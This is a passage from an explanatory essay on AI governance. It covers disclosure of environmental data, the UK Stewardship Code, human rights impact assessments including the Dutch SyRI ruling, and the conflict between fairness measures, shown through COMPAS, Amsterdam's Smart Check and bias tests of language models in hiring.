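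Most developers disclose less than this. In the same paper's audit of ten model releases on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, one reported its energy use and none reported water use. *Misinformation by Omission* (2025) examined traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. In May 2025, 84% of the text went through models with no environmental data, and 2% through models whose developers had reported energy or emissions directly. These shares predate the OpenAI and Google figures, and OpenRouter's customers may not be typical. Disclosure had improved for a while, but by early 2025 most notable new models again came without usable environmental data.

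Comparable figures for AI energy use would need common units. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026) proposes that developers publish energy per 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), ideally with separate figures for the text a model reads and the text it writes. Its illustrative values are 0.40 Wh for reading and 1.20 Wh for writing, with a blended figure of 0.48 Wh for a customer whose traffic is 90% reading. A customer whose traffic is 90% writing would use 1.12 Wh per 1,000 tokens, more than twice the blended figure.

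The proposal gives water low priority and covers only what the data centre itself uses, not the water used to generate its electricity. Volume alone is also an inadequate measure because, as *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* (2026) points out, scarcity varies by location. In a company's total, a litre from a shrinking aquifer counts the same as a litre from a river in a wet region.

The EU's AI Act requires some documentation of energy use, as *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026) notes, but documentation for a regulator doesn't necessarily reach the public. The EU has required public disclosure in other markets, starting with its energy label for household appliances in 1994.

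### Retirement

A steward's care should last until a system is safely out of use. The OECD's definition of an AI system's lifecycle ends with "retire/decommission", and UNESCO's includes disassembly and termination. An outsider could check whether an organisation has named someone with authority to shut the system down, how much notice users get, and what happens to their data and the hardware.

Notice periods are the most visible part of retiring a model. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then restored it for paying users within days after complaints, including from people who had grown attached to it. Retiring a model can evidently harm users even when its replacement is more capable. Neither text specifies how to weigh that harm against the cost or risk of keeping an old system running.

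### The UK Stewardship Code

Financial regulators had already tried to make a stewardship duty effective through public reporting. After the 2007–2009 financial crisis, a review of British banks concluded that large shareholders should have challenged boards harder. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which oversees audit and corporate governance in the UK, responded in 2010 with a Stewardship Code for fund managers and pension funds. Signatories published policies on how they would monitor companies, when they would intervene and how they would vote, or explained why they did not comply. Unlike principle 1.1, the code had identifiable stewards who managed clients' money and a regulator that read their reports.

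From 2016 the FRC graded signatories to its stewardship code, and at first only 40 reached the top tier. Two years later 200 of the 278 were in it, because more had expanded their policy statements. John Kingman's *Independent Review of the Financial Reporting Council* (2018), written for the UK business ministry, BEIS, concluded that the code was "not effective in practice". The FRC had mostly checked what investors wrote about stewardship and paid little attention to what they achieved. Kingman wanted the code to focus on outcomes, and said its abolition should be seriously considered if it still produced only boilerplate.

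Davies (2020), in *The UK Stewardship Code 2010-2020*, notes that Kingman did no empirical study of whether investors were engaging more with companies. Davies still thought Kingman's critical verdict was probably right, and blamed investors' weak incentives and limited capacity. An index fund that pays to improve a company also raises the returns of every rival tracking the same index, so it gains no advantage over them. Similarly, an AI developer that pays extra to save water in a dry region bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with everyone there, including competitors.

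Davies also contrasted the code with the UK's code for company boards. Anyone can see whether a board has the recommended committees, but the right time for an investor to intervene depends on the facts of each case, so policies written in advance could only be general.

The 2020 version of the UK Stewardship Code required reports on activities and outcomes, and the FRC began rejecting applicants. It accepted 125 of 189 in the first round, according to IR Impact's *FRC publishes signatories to new UK Stewardship Code* (2021). The new Code also expanded the definition of stewardship to include "sustainable benefits for the economy, the environment and society", which is almost as broad as principle 1.1.

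The 2026 version dropped those words. According to the law firm CMS's *New UK Stewardship Code Published*, the old definition had raised concerns that signatories might have to show that they delivered the benefits. Stewardship now means creating long-term sustainable value "for clients and beneficiaries". *UK FRC's streamlined Stewardship Code 2026 redefines long-term sustainable value*, by the law firm Linklaters, explains that shareholders decide for themselves what such value means. The investor network PRI reads the code's introduction as still expecting shareholders to consider a range of issues, but Portfolio Adviser's *FRC updates Stewardship Code and adopts amended definition* reports that some in the industry see the change as a step down from 2020.

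The FRC also promised not to remove any existing signatory after its 2026 application, in what FRC (2025) called a transition year. By July there were 290 signatories, and about 70% had shortened their reports, according to the FRC's *Latest UK Stewardship Code signatories confirmed during transition to the 2026 Code* (2026). The FRC welcomes this, and shorter reports may well be better, but their length isn't evidence that investors have become better stewards. In this case, reporting had the most effect when the regulator asked about outcomes and could refuse applicants.

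### Who decides what good care is

The 2026 definition illustrates the main objection to stewardship, which is that the people who control something also decide what looking after it means. A tenant who relies on her landlord's sense of stewardship, rather than on a legal right to repairs, cannot go to court if the repairs aren't done. Similarly, Altman could choose whether to publish a figure for ChatGPT, which figure to publish and how much to explain, and users could not make him say more.

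Defenders of stewardship reply that it covers collective and long-term harms that individual rights miss. At 0.3 millilitres each, a billion daily prompts would use 300,000 litres of water a day. No single prompt harms anyone, and a resident would struggle to prove that a particular data centre had dried up her well. People not yet born can't sue. In April 2024, in a climate case against Switzerland, the European Court of Human Rights rejected the complaints of four older women because they had not shown that climate change affected them personally to a sufficient degree, but it ruled in favour of the association they belonged to. Human rights law can therefore sometimes address collective harms, but mainly through organisations.

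The defenders are right that somebody should have a duty to prevent such harms, but that doesn't mean the developer should define the duty. In UNESCO's version, states are responsible for enforcement. For energy and water use, an outside body could set the units, require figures by location and reject reports that omit them. This would be much harder to do for the distribution of gains and losses, because governments and companies would first have to agree on what distribution is fair.

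## Building respect for human rights into AI systems

Human rights leave less to discretion than stewardship, which lets the steward decide what good care is. Each right has a duty-bearer who has to answer the holder's complaint. Courts test whether an interference with the right is justified, and if it isn't, the holder can seek a remedy, such as compensation or an order to stop. A company that endorses "respect for autonomy" as an ethical principle has not promised any of these protections.

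### The test for justified interference

Most of the rights that AI affects, including privacy and freedom of expression, allow exceptions, unlike a few rights such as freedom from torture. Courts in many countries use some version of the same four-part test to decide whether an exception is justified.

Suppose police want to scan faces at a railway station to find missing children. Legality requires a law that authorises the scanning and is clear enough for passengers to foresee when it could happen. The police also need a legitimate aim, which they have here. Necessity means that the scanning must help and that no less intrusive method would work about as well, so the plan fails if staff with photographs would find as many children. Proportionality compares the gain with the harm to passengers' rights. Finding two children a year may or may not justify scanning 50,000 faces a day. The answer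 can depend on how the system is built, since one that deletes every non-matching face within a second intrudes less than one that keeps a month of footage.

### How the Dutch SyRI system failed the test

SyRI, short for System Risk Indication, was a Dutch government system for detecting benefit, tax and labour-law fraud. From 2014, legislation allowed public bodies to pool 17 categories of personal data, including data on work, tax, housing, debt, education and health insurance. An agency replaced names with codes and compared the records with a risk model. It then restored the names on suspicious records and passed those records to a ministry inspectorate, which could issue a "risk report" marking someone as worth investigating.

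Civil rights groups and two well-known writers sued, with support from the trade union federation FNV. On 5 February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The state had argued that a risk report had no legal consequences of its own. The court found that the report still significantly affected the person's private life, so the state had to justify it.

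The court did not decide whether the SyRI legislation was clear and foreseeable enough to meet the legality requirement, because the legislation failed on other grounds. The judges accepted that its aim was legitimate and agreed that the state should use new technology against fraud. The legislation failed the last part of Article 8, which allows only interference that is "necessary in a democratic society". European judges consider necessity and proportionality together under this phrase, and the Dutch court asked whether the legislation struck a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting privacy.

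Several design choices tipped the balance against the state:

- The government kept the risk model and its indicators secret, arguing that fraudsters would otherwise adapt. As a result, the court could not check how the system worked.
- Nobody had to tell people that SyRI had processed their data or that a risk report existed. Someone who doesn't know about a report can't dispute it.
- The data categories were very broad. The Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, had warned in 2014 that it could hardly think of any personal data they left out.
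- No independent body had to check in advance whether a project needed all that data, and the state did not carry out a separate data protection impact assessment for each project.
- The government had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. The court saw a risk of statistical discrimination against poorer residents and people with a migration background, but without access to the model it could not tell whether this had happened.

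The court declared the SyRI provisions non-binding. The government did not appeal, so no higher court considered the case and the ruling has limited weight as a precedent. The ruling also did not ban risk profiling. The court might have accepted a system with fewer data categories, notice to the people it flagged and independent review. The government had some reason to worry about fraudsters learning how the model worked, but it could have shown the model to an independent reviewer in confidence.

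### What companies owe

Human rights treaties bind states, which must protect people from abuses by private parties. But if a private company's software rejects a woman's job application, she can't sue the company under the European Convention on Human Rights. She has to rely on national law, such as an equality or data protection act.

Principle 1.2 of the OECD Recommendation states that all AI actors, including companies, should uphold the rule of law and "human rights, democratic and human-centred values" at every stage of a system's life. Its examples include rights that a person can claim in many courts, such as privacy, non-discrimination and labour rights, as well as goals that individuals usually cannot claim as rights, such as diversity and social justice. AI actors should also put safeguards in place, including against misuse and uses that the developer did not intend. The principle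 does not give anyone a right, because it contains no test for when interference is justified and provides no remedy.

Companies usually fill this gap through due diligence. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, give states a duty to protect human rights and companies a responsibility to respect them. To meet that responsibility, a company should look for its actual and potential effects on people's rights, act on what it finds, track the results and communicate them. Much corporate risk management focuses on risks to the company, but due diligence under the Guiding Principles and OECD standards focuses on risks to others. The OECD describes its approach as "outward-facing" because it looks at harm to people, society and the environment. If an AI system discriminates against applicants, for example, the company should consider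 the harm to them as well as its own risk of a lawsuit, because most of them will never sue.

### An assessment step by step

Most human rights assessments follow a similar sequence. A hospital, for example, might want software to predict which patients will miss their appointments so that it can double-book their slots.

The hospital starts by mapping the context, writing down what the software predicts, which data it uses, who supplies it and what staff will do with the predictions. The planned use matters because a prediction that triggers a reminder call harms hardly anyone, while one that triggers double-booking can leave two patients waiting for one doctor.

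Then it identifies the people affected and their rights. If the model learns from postcodes and past attendance, it may mostly flag people without cars, shift workers and people with chronic illnesses. Their rights to health care and non-discrimination are at stake, as well as their privacy. The patients who share their slots are affected too, although the software makes no prediction about them.

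Consultation can reveal facts that are missing from the data. For example, kidney patients might explain that they arrive late because the hospital's transport runs late. A data scientist looking only at attendance records would attribute the lateness to the patients.

The OECD's guidance bases severity on how grave a harm is, how many people it affects and how far it can be undone. Likelihood is a separate factor. Suppose a hospital double-books 1,000 patients a year. Most lose an hour, but ten miss a cancer check, and doctors may be unable to undo the harm of a late diagnosis. Averaging the harm over all 1,000 patients would hide those ten cases, so the hospital should rate their risk separately.

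Some safeguards remove the harm. The hospital could exclude cancer clinics from double-booking, or use the predictions only to offer transport. It should also find out whether texting every patient would reduce missed appointments as much as the software would. If so, the software fails the necessity test and the hospital shouldn't buy it.

The hospital has to have redress ready before launch. A patient who loses a slot needs to know why, whom to contact and how soon she can get another appointment. The OECD's list of possible remedies also includes compensation, medical and psychological care, apologies and shutting the system down. Finally, the hospital sets a date to repeat the work, and does so earlier if the supplier changes the model or complaints rise.

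### Four methods compared

Four international methods cover most of these steps, but they differ in who must use them and how much say affected people have.

| Method | Intended users | Legal force | Consulting affected people | Redress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe, HUDERIA | Public and private bodies | Voluntary guidance | A separate stage | Part of the mitigation plan |
| UNESCO, Ethical Impact Assessment | Mainly public bodies buying AI | Voluntary | Covered by its questions | Under accountability |
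| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies and some private deployers | Binding | Encouraged, not required | Deployer describes complaint arrangements |
| OECD due diligence guidance | Companies along the whole value chain | Voluntary | Part of every step | A separate step |

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, adopted HUDERIA through its committee on AI in November 2024. An organisation using the method first analyses the context to see whether a system is risky enough to need a fuller study. It then consults stakeholders, rates each possible harm by scale, scope, reversibility and probability, and writes a mitigation plan. HUDERIA is the closest of the four to a human rights assessment in the strict sense, because it begins with rights and also covers effects on democracy and the rule of law.

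UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment, published in 2023, is a long questionnaire. The first part includes a proportionality screening, in which officials explain why they need AI and whether a simpler method would do. The second part works through UNESCO's principles, such as fairness, sustainability and transparency. This breadth makes it useful for buying software, but because it mixes rights with other values, an official could conclude that a good answer on sustainability makes up for a poor one on privacy.

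Article 27 of the EU AI Act is the only one of the four that creates a legal duty. Public bodies and private providers of public services must assess how most kinds of high-risk AI system would affect fundamental rights before first using them. Companies that use AI to score people's credit or to price life and health insurance must do the same. They must all describe how and how often they will use the system, whom it is likely to affect, the specific risks of harm, the arrangements for human oversight and what they will do if harm occurs. They must then notify the regulator of the results.

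The duty has large gaps. Article 27 doesn't cover a private employer that uses AI to sort job applicants, even though the Act classes such systems as high-risk. Nor does it explicitly require a judgement on necessity and proportionality, which the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, requires in its own impact assessments. Under the GDPR, an organisation that can't reduce a high risk must consult the regulator before going ahead, whereas Article 27 requires only notification.

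Under the OECD's six-step guidance, a company embeds responsible conduct in its policies, identifies adverse impacts, prevents or mitigates them, tracks the results, communicates what it did and helps provide a remedy. All OECD member countries, 17 partner governments and the EU back the guidance, according to the OECD's blog. The guidance's main contribution is a way to divide responsibility among companies, which it explains through hypothetical cases.

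In one example, a company buys software that monitors workers' emails and moods, and uses it to help dismiss staff whom it suspects of organising a union. The developer contributed to the harm because the intended use was likely to cause it, the product lacked safeguards and the customer had a bad record. The developer should therefore stop contributing and help to provide a remedy. If a university had bought the same software for research and then secretly monitored its own staff, the developer would not have contributed to the harm, because it had no reason to foresee this use.

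A company can also have a direct link to harm that a supplier causes. In another of the OECD's cases, a company developing a skin cancer detector buys images from a supplier whose workers suffer psychologically from labelling graphic pictures. The company didn't cause this, but should press the supplier to change. If it keeps buying and does nothing, it may go from being linked to the harm to contributing to it.

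The guidance calls due diligence "a standard of improvement" rather than perfection. This makes sense for a company with thousands of customers, but it is weaker than the proportionality test, under which a court asks whether an interference was justified at the time. An employer's later improvement does not help a worker who has already lost her job. The guidance also accepts that consulting people about each product may be practical only in some high-risk settings.

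In *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, the civil society network OECD Watch criticises the guidance for giving too few detailed examples of harm and for not addressing governments as users, and potential misusers, of AI. The second criticism is valid, since the guidance would apply to a company that supplied software for a system like SyRI but not to the ministry that ran it. OECD Watch does welcome the guidance's attention to consultation and remedy. When the OECD matched the guidance's steps to other frameworks, it found nothing in the AI Act to list under remediation. The Act lets people complain to a regulator and, for some high-risk systems, ask for an explanation of a decision, but neither repairs the harm.

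### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI would put similar duties into a treaty. Governments that join must ensure that activities throughout an AI system's life are consistent with human rights, and must adopt measures on dignity, transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability. People whose rights a system significantly affects should get enough information to contest decisions, and should be able to complain to an authority. Each government must also ensure that risks are identified, assessed and mitigated, taking into account the views of those affected, and consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. HUDERIA is one way to carry out the risk duties, but the treaty doesn't require it.

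The convention applies fully to public authorities and to private companies acting for them. For all other private activity, governments can either apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies directly or take "other appropriate measures" that fit its purpose. In declarations attached to the Council of Europe (2024) text, Norway said it would apply the obligations to private actors, while Ukraine chose other measures without specifying them. The EU will apply the obligations mainly through the AI Act, so the treaty may add little for private employers there, who already fall outside the Act's Article 27.

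Governments need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still comply with international human rights law. The convention doesn't cover national defence at all. Governments report to a conference of the parties, but the convention doesn't let individuals bring complaints to an international body. A resident of a Council of Europe state who wants an international ruling still has to use the older European Convention on Human Rights, as the SyRI claimants could have done if they had lost in the Dutch courts.

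By September 2026, the convention had 21 signatures and one ratification, by the EU in May, according to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026). Signatories include the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed since that condition was met. Even if four more signatories, including three member states, had ratified in early December 2026, the earliest it could have taken effect was April 2027. Until it takes effect, the convention binds nobody, though under the general law of treaties signatories should not act to defeat its purpose.

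### Whether assessments become paperwork

Critics of impact assessments say that organisations fill in the forms after deciding to go ahead. Little systematic evidence exists on the quality of completed AI rights assessments, and much of it concerns older duties under data protection law.

South Wales Police began using live facial recognition in public places in 2017 and had written a data protection impact assessment. In August 2020, in a case brought by Cardiff resident Ed Bridges, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales found the assessment deficient. It had assumed that the scanning did not infringe people's privacy rights, so it failed to address the main legal problem, which was that individual officers had too much freedom to decide whom to look for and where. The force had also never properly checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. However, the court saw no error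 in the lower court's finding that the uses in question were proportionate, so an assessment can be deficient even when the use it covers is proportionate.

AI systems are often used without a risk assessment. In October 2024, more than four years after the SyRI ruling, the Netherlands Court of Audit reported that central government bodies had not assessed the risks of more than half of the AI systems they used.

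For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK whose employers already relied on AI. Thirteen described a rush to introduce AI without properly considering the risks, eleven described an over-reliance on good faith, and eight described a lack of tools for assessing AI. Ten said they had to trust other companies' compliance blindly. The researchers found participants through their own professional networks and did not interview any machine-learning engineers. The answers show how people in these jobs see these problems, but they don't measure the quality of any completed AI assessment.

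The same dispute has a longer history in environmental law. Since 1970, US federal agencies have had to study the environmental effects of major projects. In 1989, the Supreme Court held in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* that the law prohibits uninformed decisions but not unwise ones, so an agency could describe the damage accurately and then approve the project. The same complaint applies to Article 27, since a deployer can list serious risks to people's rights, notify the regulator and start using the system, unless some other rule prohibits it.

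Supporters have two good replies. First, a written assessment gives outsiders something to test. Bridges won partly because the police had written down their reasoning and the judges could find the mistake in it. Second, early assessment changes designs while changes are still easy to make, as when the hospital decides to offer transport before it has trained anyone to double-book. This second claim is plausible but hard to confirm, because organisations rarely publish the plans they dropped.

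The first reply works only if somebody outside the organisation can read the assessment and has the power to act on it. In the Netherlands, the Council of State pointed out how broad SyRI's data was before the system started. Its advice did not bind the government, and the system was stopped only when a court ruled against it six years later.

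## Fairness and the conflict between its measures

The judges in the SyRI case saw a risk of discrimination but couldn't check for it without access to the model. Access would have helped only partly, because the same system can pass one test of fairness and fail another. Nearly all sets of AI principles include fairness, but they rarely specify a test, and they use the word for at least four different requirements.

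### What principle sets mean by fairness

Fairness covers several demands, and an AI system can meet one while failing others. Suppose a bank uses AI to decide on loan applications. Non-discrimination means that applicants shouldn't do worse because of their ethnicity or sex. Equal access means, for example, that a blind customer can apply using a screen reader. Some texts call for the benefits to be shared, so that cheaper lending reaches poor districts as well as rich ones. Others call for a fair procedure, in which a rejected applicant learns the reasons and can ask a person to reconsider. The bank could use a model with no ethnic bias in an app that blind people can't use, or it could offer appeals and still uphold biased rejections.

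The OECD Recommendation spreads these demands across its first three principles without defining any of them. The European Commission's expert group put most of them under fairness, which it divided into a substantive part (bias and the distribution of benefits and burdens) and a procedural part (ways to contest a decision).

An auditor can check access by trying the app, and appeals by counting how many succeed. Discrimination is harder to establish because statisticians have proposed several measures of it, and these often give opposite results for the same system.

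### Four measures of equal treatment

The table below lists fairness measures for a system that flags people it predicts will have some outcome, such as defaulting on a loan or committing another crime. Y = 1 means a person actually has the outcome, and Y = 0 means they don't. F = 1 means the system flags them, and S is the score used to decide whether to flag them. P stands for probability. Each measure requires the quantity in the last column to be the same in every group.

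| Measure | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The system flags the same share of each group | P(F = 1) |
| Equal error rates | People without the outcome are equally likely to get a wrong flag, and people with it are equally likely to escape one | P(F = 1 given Y = 0) and P(F = 0 given Y = 1) |
| Equal precision | A flag is equally likely to be right | P(Y = 1 given F = 1) |
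| Calibration | People with the same score are equally likely to have the outcome | P(Y = 1 given S = s), for every score s |

The two error rates are the false positive rate (FPR) and the false negative rate (FNR). Precision is also called positive predictive value (PPV).

A calibrated score can still produce unequal precision across groups. Suppose a system flags 100 people in each of two groups, and every flagged person has a score of either 90% or 60%. If 80 of the flagged people in the first group have the higher score, about 84 of that group's flags will be right. If only 20 in the second group have the higher score, about 66 of that group's flags will be right.

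#### A worked case

Groups A and B have 1,000 members each. The base rate, the share of a group that has the outcome, is 50% in group A and 20% in group B. In both groups, the system finds 80% of the true cases, and 80% of its flags are correct.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 500 | 200 |
| People flagged | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 400 | 160 |
| Wrong flags | 100 | 40 |
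| Share of the group flagged | 50% | 20% |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 100 of 500, or 20% | 40 of 800, or 5% |

The supplier can advertise that a flag means the same thing in both groups, while a critic can object that an innocent member of group A is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as an innocent member of group B. Both claims are true, and a manager told only to "be fair" has no way to decide between them.

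The manager also cannot equalize the false positive rates without affecting other measures. Raising group B's rate to 20% would flag another 120 innocent people and lower precision there to 50%. Cutting group A's rate to 5% while keeping precision at 80% would leave only 25 wrong flags and 100 right ones, so the system would miss 400 of the 500 true cases. If the system instead met demographic parity by flagging 350 people in each group, at least 150 of those in group B would be innocent, because that group has only 200 true cases.

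### Why no system can satisfy every measure

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, traced the conflict to a single equation, which follows from the definitions. In a group of N people with base rate p, there are pN true cases, and the system finds (1 − FNR) × pN of them. Precision is the number of correct flags divided by all flags, so the number of wrong flags equals the number of correct ones times (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome gives the false positive rate:

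FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5% for group B. If two groups have the same precision and false negative rate but different base rates, the first factor differs, so their false positive rates must differ too. The exceptions are trivial or unattainable, such as a system whose flags are never wrong.

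Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores rather than flags, using three conditions. First, within each group, scores should match how often the outcome occurs, so about 70% of people with a score of 70% should have it. Second, the average score of people who have the outcome should be the same in every group. Third, the average score of people who don't have the outcome should also be the same in every group. A scoring method can satisfy all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

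A short calculation shows why. Suppose the average score is y among people with the outcome and x among people without it. The first condition makes a group's overall average score equal its base rate p, so p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, or x = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − y). In the worked case, group A needs x = 1 − y and group B needs x = 0.25 × (1 − y). The same x and y satisfy both equations only when y is 1 and x is 0, which is perfect prediction.

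Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that even approximately meeting the conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The theorem applies to any way of assigning scores, including a panel of human experts, so replacing the software with people does not remove the conflict.

### The COMPAS dispute

Both proofs grew out of an argument over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores American defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. In May 2016, the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of people scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. Among those who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk. ProPublica concluded that the tool was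 biased against Black people.

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that its flags were about equally reliable for both groups. In ProPublica's own data, 63% of the Black defendants flagged as higher risk reoffended, compared with 59% of the white defendants flagged. Other critics showed that the scores were well calibrated. Some also objected that ProPublica's cutoff for "higher risk", a score above 4, was too low, but Chouldechova also found a large gap in error rates at a cutoff of 7.

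ProPublica and Northpointe both had mostly correct figures but used different measures. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Putting these base rates into the equation, with ProPublica's figures for precision and false negatives, gives false positive rates of about 44% and 23%, very close to the ones ProPublica reported. If only the base rates had differed, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have been about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. It was 1.9 times as high, mainly because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders. The base rates therefore explain much of the gap, but Northpointe could not have attributed all of it to them.

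The gap can cause harm even when precision is equal. Chouldechova considered a sentencing policy that gives defendants rated high-risk the maximum penalty and those rated low-risk the minimum. If the maximum were three years and the minimum one year, then among defendants who would never reoffend, Black defendants would serve about five months longer on average than white defendants.

The data also record arrests rather than crimes. Imagine two groups in which 300 of every 1,000 people reoffend, but police catch 60% of the reoffenders in one group and 40% in the other. The recorded base rates would be 18% and 12%. A tool that predicted arrests perfectly would rate the first group as 50% riskier than the second, although both reoffend at the same rate. None of the four measures would reveal this, because all of them are calculated as if the recorded outcomes were the true ones.

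### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam chose its fairness measure in advance for Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for investigation, whereas COMPAS's developers had to defend theirs after the fact. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a higher share of those cases, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, the city carried out a data protection impact assessment, a human rights assessment and an ethical review.

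The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports got the code and documents through a public records request, and the city ran its tests on data that privacy law prevented it from sharing. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes a model that calculated a risk score from 15 pieces of information and flagged any applicant who scored above 0.56. The model did not use gender or ethnic background, though its designers knew that other items could act as stand-ins for them. A flag did not mean rejection, but investigators could demand bank statements from flagged applicants, summon them to meetings and visit their homes.

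The training data came from past investigations, so the model could learn any prejudice that caseworkers had shown. The data were also quite unlike the real applicants. More than half the cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people on benefits.

The figures for the first version show the same conflict as the worked case:

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
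|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 33.3% | 39.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 43.9% | 25.9% |

The second row suggests bias against Dutch applicants, while three others suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants. The city chose the measure in the third row, arguing that it should spread the burden of needless investigations evenly over the groups. This aim is defensible, but the measure can still leave innocent people in one group at greater risk of a wrong flag. If 10% of each group is wrongly flagged, and half of one group but 90% of the other has nothing to investigate, an innocent person's risk is 20% in the first group and 11% in the second.

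To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data. Among cases that merited investigation, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. It did the opposite among the other cases. Before the reweighting, applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. Afterwards the two groups were wrongly flagged at nearly equal rates, but the gap in the reliability of flags grew, as did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants.

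The city then used the reweighted model on all incoming applications from June to August 2023, and the bias reversed. Dutch applicants were now more likely than non-Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men. The number of investigations rose, but the chance of finding a real problem hardly changed. In November 2023, the city announced it was shelving the system.

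Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low, which would explain the extra investigations but not the reversed bias. Chance may explain some of the reversal, since three months of applications become a small sample once analysts split them by group. The city also failed to reproduce some of its earlier results exactly, so the precise figures are somewhat uncertain.

The theorems rule out perfect scores on every measure at once, but not progress on several. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far in treating the trade-off as whack-a-mole, in which reducing one kind of bias always increases another. The table implies that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data and 47% of the Dutch ones merited investigation. A perfect model would have flagged the two groups at rates 13 percentage points apart, instead of the actual 18, with no wrong flags in either group. Greater accuracy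 could have narrowed every gap in the table. Reweighting can't do that reliably, because it mostly moves errors from one group to another.

Guo and Geiger (2025), in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, asked whether programs like Amsterdam's can ever be fair. The model met the city's target on old applications but missed it on new ones. One failed pilot can't answer the question, but it does undermine the idea that a well-meaning organisation only has to pick a measure and optimise for it.

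### Tests of language models in hiring

Researchers usually test language models for bias by giving a model two CVs that are identical except for the name, which is changed to suggest another race or sex, and comparing the results. This test doesn't need base rates, so the impossibility results don't apply. It is closest to the everyday idea of discrimination, that someone got a worse result because of who they are.

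In 2025, Jiafu An and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 CVs with randomised details. The models tended to score women higher than men with similar qualifications, and Black men lower than comparable white men. These differences would change the chance of being hired by roughly one to three percentage points. A test that compared only Black with white applicants, or only women with men, could have missed the result for Black men.

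The same year, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found that results depend heavily on how realistic the test is. Several models showed little bias when the prompt was simple and told them not to discriminate. When the researchers added details a real employer might include, such as a description of the company's culture and an instruction to be selective, the models favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, with gaps in interview rates of up to 12%. Anti-discrimination instructions no longer prevented this. Editing the models' internal representations of race and sex usually brought the gap below 1%.

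The direction of bias evidently varies with the model and the prompt, so an employer can't rely on a supplier's general test. All these models are also several generations old. A model could also pass every name-swap test but still reject mothers disproportionately, because it marks down applicants for gaps in employment. Only comparing outcomes between groups would reveal that.

Human reviewers may not catch a biased recommendation. Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose candidates with the help of a simulated AI that preferred one racial group. When the bias was severe, participants followed the AI's recommendations up to 90% of the time.

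### How discrimination law chooses

Discrimination law has long dealt with both kinds of test. In EU and British law, direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as ethnicity. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. An employer that marks down applicants for gaps in employment would have to justify the practice in that way. US lawyers draw a similar distinction between disparate treatment and disparate impact.

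#### The four-fifths rule

US federal guidelines from 1978 set a numerical threshold for disparate impact. If one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, agencies generally take this as evidence of adverse impact. An employer that interviews 20% of male and 10% of female applicants has a ratio of 50%, which is below the 80% threshold. In the worked case, if a flag meant rejection, 50% of group A and 80% of group B would be selected. The ratio would be 62.5%, so the system would fail the four-fifths test even though its precision is equal for both groups.

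The rule applies demographic parity, with some tolerance, only as a first step. The employer can respond that its selection method is related to the job and consistent with business necessity, and the applicant can then point to an equally good method with a smaller impact. US law therefore uses group outcomes to decide which tests need a justification, and the main justification is that the test predicts job performance.

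A developer could equalise error rates by setting a different cutoff for each group, but the US Civil Rights Act has forbidden employers since 1991 to adjust scores or cutoffs on employment tests by race or sex. An employer whose test fails a fairness measure therefore has to look for a better test.

#### The federal retreat

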